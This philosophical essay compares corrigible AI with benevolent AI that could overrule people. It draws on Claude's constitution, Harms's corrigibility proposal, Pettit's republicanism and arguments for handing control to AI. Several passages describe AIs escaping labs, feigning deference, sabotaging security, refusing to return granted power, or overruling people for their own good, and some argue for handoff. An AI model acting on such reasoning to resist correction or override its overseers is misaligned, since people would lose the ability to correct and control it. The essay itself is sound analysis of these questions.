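Anthropic wants Claude to be honest, thoughtful and caring about the world while being very helpful. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Anthropic asks for this because training may have given Claude mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives reasons for most of its guidance instead of just listing rules, so an AI that found those reasons convincing would defer by its own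 judgement.

Claude defers more to correction than to instructions, which it need not always follow. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage under which Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector". It may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must make clear that it isn't helping, and it may not secretly do a worse job. At the waterworks, such an AI might refuse to write a leaflet falsely claiming that fluoride is a deadly poison, but it wouldn't stop the engineers from turning off the fluoride pump.

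How long such an AI keeps deferring depends on how long it accepts the reason for deferring. If the reason is that nobody can yet verify an AI's values, it weakens as people get better at verifying them, which is presumably what Anthropic intends. It also weakens if the AI becomes wrongly convinced that its values are fine. In a comment on *Claude's new constitution*, one reader reports that many acquaintances prefer OpenAI's strategy, which they describe as simply making models obey orders. They worry that Anthropic is giving its models long-term goals, and that such goals make it easier for an AI to conclude that it must subvert human oversight for the greater good.

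That is a serious worry, but an AI that has learned to obey without any reason also has a weakness. In a situation unlike anything in its training, it has no basis for working out the right response, whereas an AI that understands why people want to be able to correct it might see that the reason still applies. It is hard to know whether the worry or the weakness matters more for a superintelligence, since most of what it does would be unlike its training.

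An AI that refuses monstrous orders but accepts retraining protects people from a tyrant only until the tyrant retrains it. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine *appropriate* oversight, which leaves room to treat a thief or a usurper differently from a legitimate overseer, but the AI then has to judge who is legitimate. If a president ignores a court ruling and the AI decides that he is no longer legitimate, it has settled a constitutional crisis by itself. An outcome scheme that listed this future under "humans in control" would have to add that their control lasts only as long as the AI recognises their authority.

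### Deference as the only aim

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would rather build an AI with no values except deference. Potham and Harms propose an AI whose overriding aim is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. It would accept shutdown or new goals without resistance, report its own flaws without being asked, and seek advice before doing anything irreversible. If told to maximise a company's profits, it would first ask over what period and by what means, and whether it should point out harm to others. It would also make sure the company could withdraw the instruction at any time.

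Harms leaves out other values mainly because they compete with deference. An AI that wants to cure cancer, for example, has a reason to resist being switched off, while an AI that only wants people to be able to correct it does not. Harms argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that any grander preference, even one we agree with, will become distorted as the AI improves itself, and could lead a powerful enough AI to attempt a violent takeover.

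Potham and Harms also suggest that an AI might help people fix small errors in its goals. If it mostly wanted people to be able to correct it, it would help them find the ways in which it didn't, and so become more correctable. They call this a hypothesis, and Harms said in October 2025 that essentially nobody had tested the approach. *Corrigibility Transformation* has since shown, in navigation puzzles and with language models that write code, that goals can be constructed so that an AI accepts shutdown and changes without becoming worse at its task.

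The drawback of Harms's approach is that the AI does wrong when its controllers want it to. In another of the examples, a person orders a pamphlet claiming that Hollywood invented the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms count the refusal as a failure, for the same reason as in the food bank example. Their position is consistent, since an AI that refused terrible orders would need its own view of what is terrible, and that view could be wrong. But the same reasoning would also apply to orders for things much worse than a pamphlet.

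Harms calls his own plan "extremely dangerous" and would much prefer to slow AI development. *Corrigibility should be an AI's Only Goal*, which restates his case for a wider audience, treats deference as a way to buy time while the risk from AI is acute. Its author doesn't know whether deference would make sense in the long term.

### Whom would it serve?

Critics ask who would give the orders. In practice, a few specific people will correct the AI, though it is easy to imagine doing so oneself or "humanity" doing it. One critic argues on a forum that deference also gives usurpers more time. If an AI will obey whoever holds the controls, a general can wait for years until he is sure how powerful it is, then send soldiers to the data centre. He has to act before the AI is finished if its builders are instead giving it good values that nobody can change.

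The same critic expects the values that builders give an AI to be better than the orders a ruler would give it, because people whose job is to write down what is good for everyone may try to do that, while a committee with an obedient superintelligence will mostly decide what it wants next. This is plausible but far from certain. The builders could give the AI values that favour themselves, and nobody could ever remove those values.

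Some defenders of deference reply that an absolute ruler might be generous. Past tyrants had to fear assassination and revolt, and kindness could get them killed. A ruler with a superintelligence would be safe, and could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing. But no ruler has ever been that secure, so there is no evidence of how one would behave. The struggle to control the AI may also favour ruthless people, some of whom enjoy cruelty.

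Harms has said that he would be happy to see about five wise and benevolent people, chosen by the world's governments, in charge of a deferring superintelligence, but he doesn't trust governments to choose them. Potham and Harms suggest certifying the people in charge, auditing what they do, and adding technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever those people order. But an AI that cares about keeping the limits no longer has deference as its only aim, and if the limits are separate from the AI, its controllers might order it to remove them.

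### When is the kind AI the better bet?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice between a deferring AI and a kind one depends on whether one distrusts people or the AI. Suppose a society has 1,000 important decisions to make. With a deferring AI, people make the final decisions, and their mistakes reduce welfare by 50 units in total. A kind AI makes the decisions better, and its mistakes reduce welfare by only 10 units. But there is a probability *p* that its values are wrong in a way nobody can correct, which would reduce welfare by a further 10,000 units.

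The expected harm from the deferring AI is 50 units, and that from the kind AI is 10 + 10,000*p*, where *p* is the probability that its values are wrong. The two are equal when 10,000*p* = 40, so *p* = 0.4%. The society should choose the kind AI only if it is more than 99.6% sure of the AI's values, even though the kind AI's mistakes do one-fifth as much harm when all goes well.

This assumes that the people giving the orders mean well. Let *q* be the probability that a tyrant controls the deferring AI, also at a cost of 10,000. The deferring AI's expected cost is then 50 + 10,000*q*, and the two are equal when

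*p* − *q* = 0.4%

with the difference in percentage points. The kind AI is now the better bet unless its values are at least that much more likely to be wrong than the controller is to be a tyrant.

| Chance that the kind AI's values are wrong (*p*) | Chance that the controller is a tyrant (*q*) | Expected cost of deferring AI | Expected cost of kind AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 1% | 0 | 50 | 110 |
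| 1% | 0.8% | 130 | 110 |
| 5% | 1% | 150 | 510 |

If either disaster caused a loss of a million units instead of 10,000, the break-even difference would shrink to 0.004 percentage points. Everyday mistakes would hardly matter, and the choice would depend almost entirely on whether *p* or *q* was larger. People who distrust engineers and people who distrust governments could agree about how well each AI makes decisions and still choose differently.

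The two disasters may not be equally bad. People might eventually overthrow a tyrant or persuade his successor, while in the example nobody can correct the kind AI. If tyranny were half as bad, the condition would become *p* − *q*/2 = 0.4%, a change that favours the deferring AI. On the other hand, an attempt to build a deferring AI could produce one that only appears to defer. If that has probability *r* and is also a loss of 10,000, the original condition becomes *p* − *q* − *r* = 0.4%. With *p* at 1% and *q* at 0.3%, the deferring AI would be the better choice if its builders were certain to succeed, but not if they had a 1 in 200 chance of failing.

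## Are people free under a kind AI that could overrule them?

The comparison between a deferring AI and a kind one covered only harm. Someone could conclude from it that the kind AI would do less harm and still not want to live under it, because people who can't overrule an AI depend on its goodwill. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that this kind of dependence is itself a loss of freedom, even if the goodwill never runs out. If he is right, people have a reason to care who is in control apart from the need to correct mistakes.

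### A slave with a gentle master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a group of slaves whose master may whip them whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If only actual interference reduces freedom, these slaves are largely free. A slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side would even become freer over time. Many people find this hard to accept, because the slave is safer but still a slave. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that he hated slavery itself, "not its mere incidents".

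Republicans, in the philosophical sense of the word, conclude that freedom is the absence of a master. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, sets out what this means for a single choice. Someone interferes with your choice if they remove one of your options, attach a penalty to it, mislead you about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. They dominate you if they can interfere more or less at will, whether or not they ever do. Republicans call such power "arbitrary", meaning that nothing checks it. A master with very predictable habits still has arbitrary power. (Bales's discussion of domination was about power that AIs actually use.)

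Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares this theory with two others. Thomas Hobbes held that people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin thought that a free person must have every option open to her, including the ones she doesn't intend to take. Pettit adds that nobody else may have the power to close those options.

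Pettit doesn't think every small power over someone makes her unfree. He is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts, and doesn't require that they be perfectly protected. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test. But they can fail this test without knowing it, since someone may learn only years later that another person had power over her. Tegmark's protector god would therefore dominate even the people who doubt that it exists.

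### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if we're lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later said that he liked the idea. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that we shouldn't, however kind the owners. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. We ought to want freedom.
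2. Wanting freedom means not wanting anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The first three steps follow Pettit, and Sparrow focuses on the fourth. An AI that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. An AI that asked people what they wanted and listened to their answers would be better. But citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening, and Sparrow doubts they could overthrow a superintelligence. People would also fail the eyeball test, because they would have good reason to please the AI, much as pets please their owners.

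Sparrow concludes that making AI friendly would not save human freedom. He thinks that if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for freedom gives people a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

Luck explains why the friendly case matters so much. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because they will most likely arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without knowing the odds of anything worse. Likewise, if even the best possible superintelligence would be a master, people could reject superintelligence without estimating how likely the worse kinds are.

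That inference holds only if a friendly master is the best outcome superintelligence could bring. If people could build a superintelligence that they controlled together, Sparrow's argument would be a much weaker reason to stop research. The argument also depends on life without superintelligence being no worse than life under a friendly master, which someone with an incurable disease might dispute.

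### Would we want God to exist?

Luck replies by putting God in the AI's place. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anybody's choices, and nobody could remove God from power or meet God as an equal. Luck finds that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God as well as to a friendly superintelligence. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God, so people who hope that there is one have to reject a premise.

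Luck rejects the first, that we should want to be free. He thinks domination by the right kind of agent might not be so bad, though he doesn't deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. He imagines two futures in which technology makes humanity decadent, and people decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their life of luxury. In one, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against them and stops the attack. The second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while a good agent can still interfere for the right reasons.

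The comparison with God won't persuade everyone. An atheist who is glad that nobody watches over her can accept Sparrow's conclusion about both God and AI. A believer might say that God has a right to rule people that a machine built by a company lacks.

The decadent future is harder to dismiss, but it mostly shows that something should be able to stop people from killing their neighbours. Laws already do that, and Pettit doesn't think that laws dominate citizens who share control of them equally. In an example of his that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her, he is following her instructions, so he isn't her master. Humanity could likewise tell an AI to block any war of conquest unless people had kept asking for it for fifty years.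 This AI would prevent a rash attack without dominating anyone. It would not save the aliens if humanity kept asking for that long, and Luck is right that only a dominating AI could save them then.

Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power completely would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar objection by separating the value of family life from the value of the unchecked power within it. Children's rights improved family life by reducing parents' power. The benefits of a friendly superintelligence, such as new medicines, might likewise not depend on its power to overrule the people it helps.

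The decadent future is a good counterexample to the first premise if the premise means that we should want as much freedom as possible, whatever else we lose. If it means only that freedom is one of the things worth wanting, the premise still stands. But then Sparrow has shown only that a friendly superintelligence would have a drawback, which people could weigh against longer lives and an end to poverty. Luck's reply therefore weakens the case for halting research more than it weakens the claim that people would be unfree, which he grants. He also isn't confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

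### An AI that would never interfere wrongly

Some critics think "non-domination" is just an obscure name for being safe from interference, an objection the philosopher William Paley raised in 1785. On this view, if a superintelligence served people's interests so reliably that it would never interfere wrongly, people would seem to have all the security that freedom could give them.

Pettit would disagree, as his discussion of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* shows. The law and customs of her time give her husband, Torvald, power over her. Even if he wishes her nothing but good and regrets having this power, she does as she likes only because he lets her. The republican remedy is to reduce his power over her rather than to make him kinder.

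Pettit also distinguishes two senses of "possible". It may be possible *for* someone to interfere with you now, because they already have the power, or possible *that* someone will gain such power later. You have reason to worry about either possibility to the extent that it is likely. But only a person who already has the power dominates you, however unlikely they are to use it.

For example, suppose an AI could silence anyone in a town, but each resident has only a one-in-a-million chance of being silenced by it in any year. A second town has no such AI, but each year a gang has a 1% chance of arriving and silencing everyone. Residents of the second town are 10,000 times as likely to be silenced in any year. Yet Pettit would count the second town's residents as free until the gang arrives, and the first town's residents as already unfree.

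His theory doesn't tell anyone to move to the second town, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. Someone could agree that the AI's town is unfree and still choose to raise her children there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes republican freedom as one good among others, and says republicans have more work to do on how to weigh it against the rest.

An AI that served people's interests might also interfere quite often, because it would act on its own view of those interests. The waterworks AI that kept adding fluoride after the town voted against it would do so for the children's sake. Luck quotes Pettit's view that such paternalism is a clear example of domination, since the interference follows the helper's will, not that of the person helped.

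Sparrow suggests that an AI incapable of wanting to harm people might preserve human freedom, though he doubts that engineers could build one or that it would be a genuine agent. Luck answers the second doubt well by pointing out that decent people can't bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

But the suggestion is hard to square with the rest of Sparrow's argument. He says that people are unfree as long as an AI could harm them if it wanted to. An AI that will never want to harm them still has that power, just as a strong man does however kind he is. If people become free once the AI can't want to harm them, then the reliability of its kindness must matter after all, and an AI that was extremely unlikely to want to harm them would presumably leave them almost free.

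### An AI that binds itself

Suppose instead that a superintelligence publishes a code of conduct and promises to obey a human court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans disagree about what makes power non-arbitrary. Some think power is non-arbitrary if publicly known rules reliably control it, even when circumstances change. Others think the people affected must control it themselves, directly or indirectly.

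The AI's promise doesn't meet either standard by itself. A master who swears never to whip his slaves on Sundays makes their Sundays better, but they still rely on him to keep his word. The rules control the AI only if something would stop it from breaking them, or at least leave it worse off for doing so.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* examines a more careful arrangement, in which a superintelligence has authority over one specified area, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or replace the AI, and must renew its mandate periodically. The AI at least tries to do its job. The paper concludes that it would still dominate people, because the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. Republican theorists usually respond to domination by reforming an institution, but no reform of the AI's mandate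 would close that gap. A right to suspend the AI does little to protect people who lack the practical ability to do so.

This doesn't quite follow, because a large difference in power doesn't always amount to domination. A modern state could crush any of its citizens, but Pettit thinks it needn't dominate them if they control it together. They can do so partly because its soldiers and clerks are citizens too, and because voters can judge much of what it does. A superintelligence might need no human staff, and voters might not understand its decisions. The paper says that theories like Pettit's assume rulers and ruled of roughly comparable intelligence, and that nobody has yet worked out what it would mean to contest the decisions of something far more capable. It doesn't claim to prove that controlling such an AI is impossible.

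It also suggests that several superintelligences with different aims might check one another. Pettit's work helps to show when this would be enough. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that, on Pettit's theory, everybody is always dominated, because other people could band together against them. Pettit replies that a group dominates someone only if its members know that they could act together. In his example, a café full of hostile racists dominates a customer who walks in if each of them knows that the others would back him up in throwing her out.

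Ten superintelligences that distrusted one another might therefore leave people free, even if all ten together could enslave them. But the café's customers can learn whether they agree with a few glances, and superintelligences could probably find out even faster. People would be free only until the machines realised that they agreed with one another, and people might not notice when that happened.

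### What a scheme should record

The two views of freedom can classify the same futures in opposite ways:

| Future | If only interference reduces freedom | On Pettit's view |
|---|---|---|
| A kind AI could overrule people but never does | Free | Unfree |
| A kind AI sometimes overrules people for their own good | Mostly free | Unfree |
| An AI enforces many laws, and citizens securely control both it and them as equals | Less free | Free |
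| An obedient AI serves a gentle ruler who leaves people alone | Free | Unfree, except for the ruler |

The row about many laws resembles an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a distant empire rules a colony but mostly leaves it alone. The colonists rebel and win independence, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom is only the absence of interference, independence has made them less free. Pettit would say it has freed them, provided they control the new government.

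On Pettit's view, if a scheme's control column lists "AI systems" and the AI could interfere at will in people's basic liberties, those people are unfree. Adding a column for the AI's kindness would not change that, though its kindness would matter for nearly everything else. If only actual interference makes people unfree, the control column mainly helps predict how the AI will behave, and it is less useful in a scheme that describes how people live.

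Under Pettit's theory, we can conclude much less about people's freedom from the entry "humans", because a human ruler can dominate people as thoroughly as a machine can. A scheme based on his theory would classify outcomes by whether anyone, human or AI, can interfere at will with ordinary people.

Outcomes in which no one is in control are harder to assess. Pettit thinks that only an agent can dominate people, so an impersonal force can't. But he also thinks that being free to do something requires being able to do it. People who lost their land to competition between machines might therefore be dominated by no one and still not be free to farm.

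Kolodny would sort futures differently again, because on Pettit's account of his view, the central wrong is ranking below another natural person. A corporation can't be anyone's superior in that sense, and presumably an AI can't either, unless it counts as a person. So a kind AI might rule everybody without making anyone inferior, while a tyrant with an obedient AI would make all his subjects inferior to him. On Kolodny's view, people have more to fear from "humans in control" than from "AI in control", at least as far as rank is concerned.

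### An obedient AI with twelve masters

A deferring AI seems to avoid Sparrow's objection, since it gives way when people disagree with it. But suppose it takes orders only from a council of twelve people, whom nobody else can remove. The council is generous, and for twenty years it has used the AI to make everyone rich.

Pettit's standard for governments shows what is missing. It requires that citizens share, as equals, in a system that limits the state's power to stop people from leaving, to single out particular people for bad treatment, and to impose whatever general laws it likes. Pettit tests such a system by imagining someone who learns that the state will build a prison near her home. If the system works, she has good reason to think this was just tough luck and not a sign that the authorities were against her.

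The council could choose the site by a fair lottery and still fail this test, because no one could stop it from choosing the street where its critics live next time. Its subjects depend on the goodwill of its twelve members, as Nora depends on Torvald's. Kolodny might be more lenient. Pettit reads him as allowing officials to avoid lording it over people by restraining themselves, whereas Pettit wants the restraints to come from a constitution that the citizens uphold.

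The AI's obedience makes their position worse because, as *AI-enabled coups* warns, leaders with loyal AI no longer need human staff, who might refuse an order. The council might not even need to give orders. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that the people who decide how an AI is aligned may coerce its users through it. For example, if the council had trained the AI never to help organise a strike, workers could find it very hard to hold one. Whether this is coercion presumably depends partly on whether the workers can get help elsewhere. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power.

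The council could pass Pettit's test if citizens could vote it out and independent courts could cancel its orders. The AI would then have to obey the voters and the courts even when the council told it not to. That would protect citizens from the council, but only if they could rely on the AI to keep obeying the voters and the courts.

The difference between a deferring AI and a kind one is smaller than it looked. If the AI defers only because it wants to, citizens depend on that wish, much as they would depend on a kind AI's affection. They are better off in one respect, because they can give it orders and retrain it, but those powers also work only while the AI cooperates. Bob could refuse to return Andrea's keys too, but she could break open the cupboard. To be free by Pettit's standard, citizens would need a similar fallback, such as control of the AI's power supply or a rival AI that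 would take their side.

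## Is control lost when people hand it over willingly?

Citizens might also give up a fallback of that kind on purpose. Suppose a country of ten million people debates for two years whether to let a group of AIs govern it. The debate is honest, the AIs stay out of it, and 80% of voters choose to hand over the budget, the courts, the army and the power supply. The citizens no longer decide what happens in their country, but they chose to give up that control. This is a willing handover, in which people knowingly choose to transfer decisions to AI systems. Some authors call it "handoff".

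Carlsmith counts only the dominance of rogue AIs as a loss of control, so he would not count this vote as one, since nobody manipulated or coerced the voters. He accepts that the result could still be bad. He complains that writers on alignment have often confused the problem of stopping AIs from seeking power in unintended ways with the problem of making sure that things go well if AIs come to hold power by other means.

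AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out the opposing view that if AIs become much better than people at making decisions, people will probably allocate most decisions to them and will then no longer control the future. One counterargument is that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at something. This is true of calculators and route planners, whose users still choose what to calculate and where to go, but it is less reassuring about software that would make those choices too.

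### Granted power and grabbed power

Carlsmith places losses of control on a spectrum, an idea he credits to Ben Chang. The spectrum runs from cases where rogue AIs seized nearly all their power to cases where people had already granted them most of it. At one end, a lab keeps an AI in a high-security environment and only runs safety tests on it, but it escapes and takes over. At the other, AIs already run the companies, governments, courts and armies with people's consent, and then go rogue when nobody can stop them.

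Granting an AI power is not a loss of control by this definition, but it lets the AI take control more easily later. An AI that does most of a lab's security work can sabotage that security more easily than an AI that has to break in. An AI that runs the police already has a force it can use to coerce people. In the country that voted, the AIs could take control just by ignoring the next instruction.

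The table compares Carlsmith's definition with a column that records who is in control.

| Future | Who is in control | Loss of control, as Carlsmith defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens vote to let AIs govern, and the AIs keep to the terms | AI systems | No |
| AIs govern by consent, then refuse to give power back | AI systems | Yes |
| An AI escapes from a lab and takes over | AI systems | Yes |
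| A dictator's AI army conquers the world on his orders | Humans | No |

The control column has the same entry before and after the AIs refuse to give power back, although that refusal may be the most important event in the country's history. Carlsmith's definition captures the refusal, but it has a gap too. Under it, the answer for the dictator's conquests is "no", the same as for the peaceful vote, because the AI army did what its user intended. The AI would go rogue only if it ignored the dictator or kept control of the army when he asked for it back.

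A reader may know that people agreed to a handover without knowing what they agreed to. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People have handed over trust when the AIs could take over if they chose to, and decisions when the AIs in practice settle what happens, even if people could still object. He compares the second case to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but someone predicting whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

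Kokotajlo expects powerful people to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. AIs would then be able to take over the world while officials still insisted on approving things the AIs could do better and faster. One commenter objects that "handing over trust" is hard to define. A country's workers could already expropriate its shareholders if they all acted together, yet nobody would say the shareholders had handed them trust. This criticism is fair, and it raises the questions of how easily the AIs could act together and what would stop them.

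### The case for handing over

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the most developed case for a willing handover. Matthew Adelstein wrote the essay under that pen name as a visitor at the research organisation Forethought. He wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions, provided they think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to.

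He gives three reasons for handing over control. AIs could be more virtuous than people, because their builders can aim for compassion and honesty, whereas evolution was not directed at either. They could be far more competent at hard problems, such as dividing up the resources of space without wasting them in a race. They could also keep up with rapid technological change, when some threats may require a faster response than any human could give.

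The virtue argument is the weakest of these. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI models are already nicer and more reflective than people, but a chatbot gives up very little by being nice. People who seem kind sometimes change when they gain power, and nobody has seen how an AI would behave if it controlled an army.

His argument for choosing *reflective* AIs depends on comparing three possible worlds. In an optimal world, the right values guide the use of resources. In a compromise world, a fair settlement between reasonable moral views guides it. For example, if half of all people would accept one moral theory after reflection, 30% a second and 20% a third, the AIs would decide as a parliament with seats in those proportions would. In an unguided world, no particular set of moral values guides events, and decisions result from habit, bargaining and competition, much as they do now.

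Bentham's Bulldog expects a well-executed handover to produce the optimal world if there are objective moral truths and the compromise world if there aren't. Without a handover, he expects the unguided world, because people spend little time working out what is right and often keep doing what they believe is wrong. AIs that only maximise profits would also lead to an unguided world. A control column would separate the human-run and AI-run versions of that world, but he sees the same basic fault in both.

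He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than 10% of the value of a compromise. An unguided world would then have less than 1% of the value of an optimal one. The gaps are so large partly because moral theories differ on what to do with huge resources. On one theory, the best world has the most total welfare, even if it is spread thinly over an enormous number of barely happy lives. On another, a new life is good only if its welfare is above a certain level, so the first theory's ideal world might be worse than nothing.

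These estimates make a handover look attractive even if it will probably fail. If the optimal world scores 100, the unguided world 1, and a failed handover 0, a handover is the better bet when its chance of success is above 1%. But if a failed handover could be as bad as the optimal world is good, scoring −100, the chance of success would have to be above 50.5%. Someone who thought a decent human-run future was worth 50 would want at least even odds, even if failure scored 0. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that an unguided world might also be terrible, for instance if people mistreated vast numbers of digital minds. The result depends at least as much on how bad the failures are as on how good the best world is.

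He doesn't recommend handing over to whatever AI comes first. He sets six conditions:

- There is strong evidence that the AIs are aligned and have no hidden schemes.
- They are good at philosophy and want to find moral truths, including ones that people don't accept.
- They are willing to revise their values and don't want to lock in the ones they happen to have.
- Their preferences are coherent and change only for good reasons.
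- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they get, which for most decisions means immensely more intelligent than people.
- They have done well on smaller matters, such as running a company, and people have then taken important decisions in consultation with them for a while.

### When officials only sign

Tom Davidson reaches a similar conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Davidson objects that they treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a "grave mistake" not to hand over control to aligned AI. He thinks it will be reasonable to regard human decision-making as an inefficiency, and asks readers to imagine a ten-year-old making the big decisions.

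According to one reply to Davidson, who holds power depends on whom the government's AIs are aligned to. If they serve the state as an institution, no human has much real power over them, and officials will merely approve what the AIs decide. If they serve particular people, such as a president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship. The reply's example is the British monarchy. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say in what the taxes are or how the government spends them.

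Another reader points out that British kings were forced into this role. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later monarchs learned to give way peacefully. The monarchy is therefore better evidence that people can take power by force than that its holders can lose it without noticing.

Davidson isn't much troubled by officials who only sign off on AI decisions. He cares whether the decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and thinks a human veto would do harm, as it would if a beginner could veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

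The chess comparison supports him only in part. Carlsen and the beginner agree about what winning is, so the beginner has nothing to contribute. But citizens and their AIs may disagree about what makes a country good. That depends partly on what the citizens want, so a town that prefers a slow ferry to a fast bridge isn't making a mistake.

The worry about officials is strongest when a handover is concealed, because voters who believe a minister decides cannot consent to an AI deciding instead. In the country that voted, everybody knows who decides, so the ministers could stop signing things altogether. But a government that adopted AI advice one department at a time, and never held a vote, could end up with the same division of power even though nobody had willingly handed over anything.

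### Consent under pressure

People might vote for a handover because they fear the alternative. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* assumes this would be the usual reason. The worry is that without a handover, the AIs would not have enough time to deal with outside dangers, such as a rogue superintelligence or a rival lab about to create one. In one version of this argument, the rival is three months away, while learning to build very powerful AI safely would take 25 to 125 years of intellectual work, which is 100 to 500 times as long. AIs that have to wait for people to understand each step would get less of that work done.

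Fear doesn't make consent meaningless. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation because she would otherwise die has still consented. But two rival countries react to each other's decisions, whereas an illness doesn't react to the patient's. Each government might consent to handing its army to AI because the other could do so first, even though both would prefer that neither did.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects that by default people will voluntarily grant AIs more and more power in a vicious cycle until the AIs control the future, even if each AI is aligned with its user and developer. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long after that. Under Carlsmith's definition, this handover would be a loss of control only if the AIs went rogue along the way.

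Pressure also makes the six conditions harder to meet, since a government with three months to spare will not spend ten years testing AIs on companies. Bentham's Bulldog proposes strict rules about who may build influential AIs, like those that keep nuclear bombs out of private hands, and possibly a joint international project. That would help, but countries able to agree on such rules might also be able to agree to wait.

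*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* offers a more hopeful guess that AIs with human values would also be frightened by the speed of progress. They would probably be better than people at negotiating a slowdown, so things might calm down within weeks. The handover would then remove the pressure that caused it, but that doesn't settle whether people would get their power back.

### Binding people who never voted

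People born after the vote will live under AIs they didn't choose. Bentham's Bulldog points out that something similar happens without AI, since every generation leaves the future to people with different values, and few of us would want to stop our descendants from changing our values. He also notes that leaving power with humans can be hard to undo, because humans have kept harmful institutions for very long periods.

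The comparison with descendants weakens his argument in one respect. The girl would ordinarily inherit the power her parents gave up by growing old, but here the AIs inherit it, and because they need not grow old, they may never have to give it up.

Ideally, he would make an early handover reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. A Forethought podcast in which he and Fin Moorhouse discuss the essay also covers the opposite option, which is to "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do to him so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Without such a constraint, people might take back power as soon as the AIs did something right but unpopular. But the same constraint would also prevent people from taking back power if the AIs did something wrong.

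Making a handover reversible takes more than a clause in a constitution. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might hand power back, for example because they discovered that their values were flawed and were honest enough to act on it. It concludes that people should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. The country that voted could go further and let the handover expire after thirty years unless a new vote renewed it. It could also keep one province under human government, so that some people would still know how to run a hospital budget if voters ended the handover.

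An expiry date helps only if the AIs respect it. People who hand over power too soon may therefore depend on the AIs to correct the mistake, whereas people who keep it too long can still hand it over later. This is a reason to wait while delay does little harm, but not to wait forever.

### Who could check the AI's ethics?

Even with good intentions and honest consent, AIs could lock in a moral mistake. Bentham's Bulldog wants them to avoid locking in any values until they are quite certain those values are right, but people have been quite certain of many things that were wrong. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, Price and Vold start from the idea that safe machines would have to be ethically superhuman, and ask whether such machines would then have to police human values. An AI convinced that eating meat is a grave wrong might close every butcher's shop in the country. The customers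 couldn't tell whether it had ended an atrocity or taken away part of many people's way of life for nothing.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that the future will have strange values in any case. Either people lock in their present values, which would be as frightening as if the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs, or values will drift until we would no longer recognise them. But when values change over three centuries, people take part in the change by arguing with their parents and children. That process may be slow and unreliable, but it differs from being given the conclusions of someone else's reflection.

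Skill at philosophy is the hardest condition to check. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified, and thinks AI is reasonably likely but not guaranteed to succeed at philosophy. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs surpass the best humans, and designing benchmarks. Running a company well would show that an AI is competent, but would be weak evidence about how it would decide which lives are worth creating.

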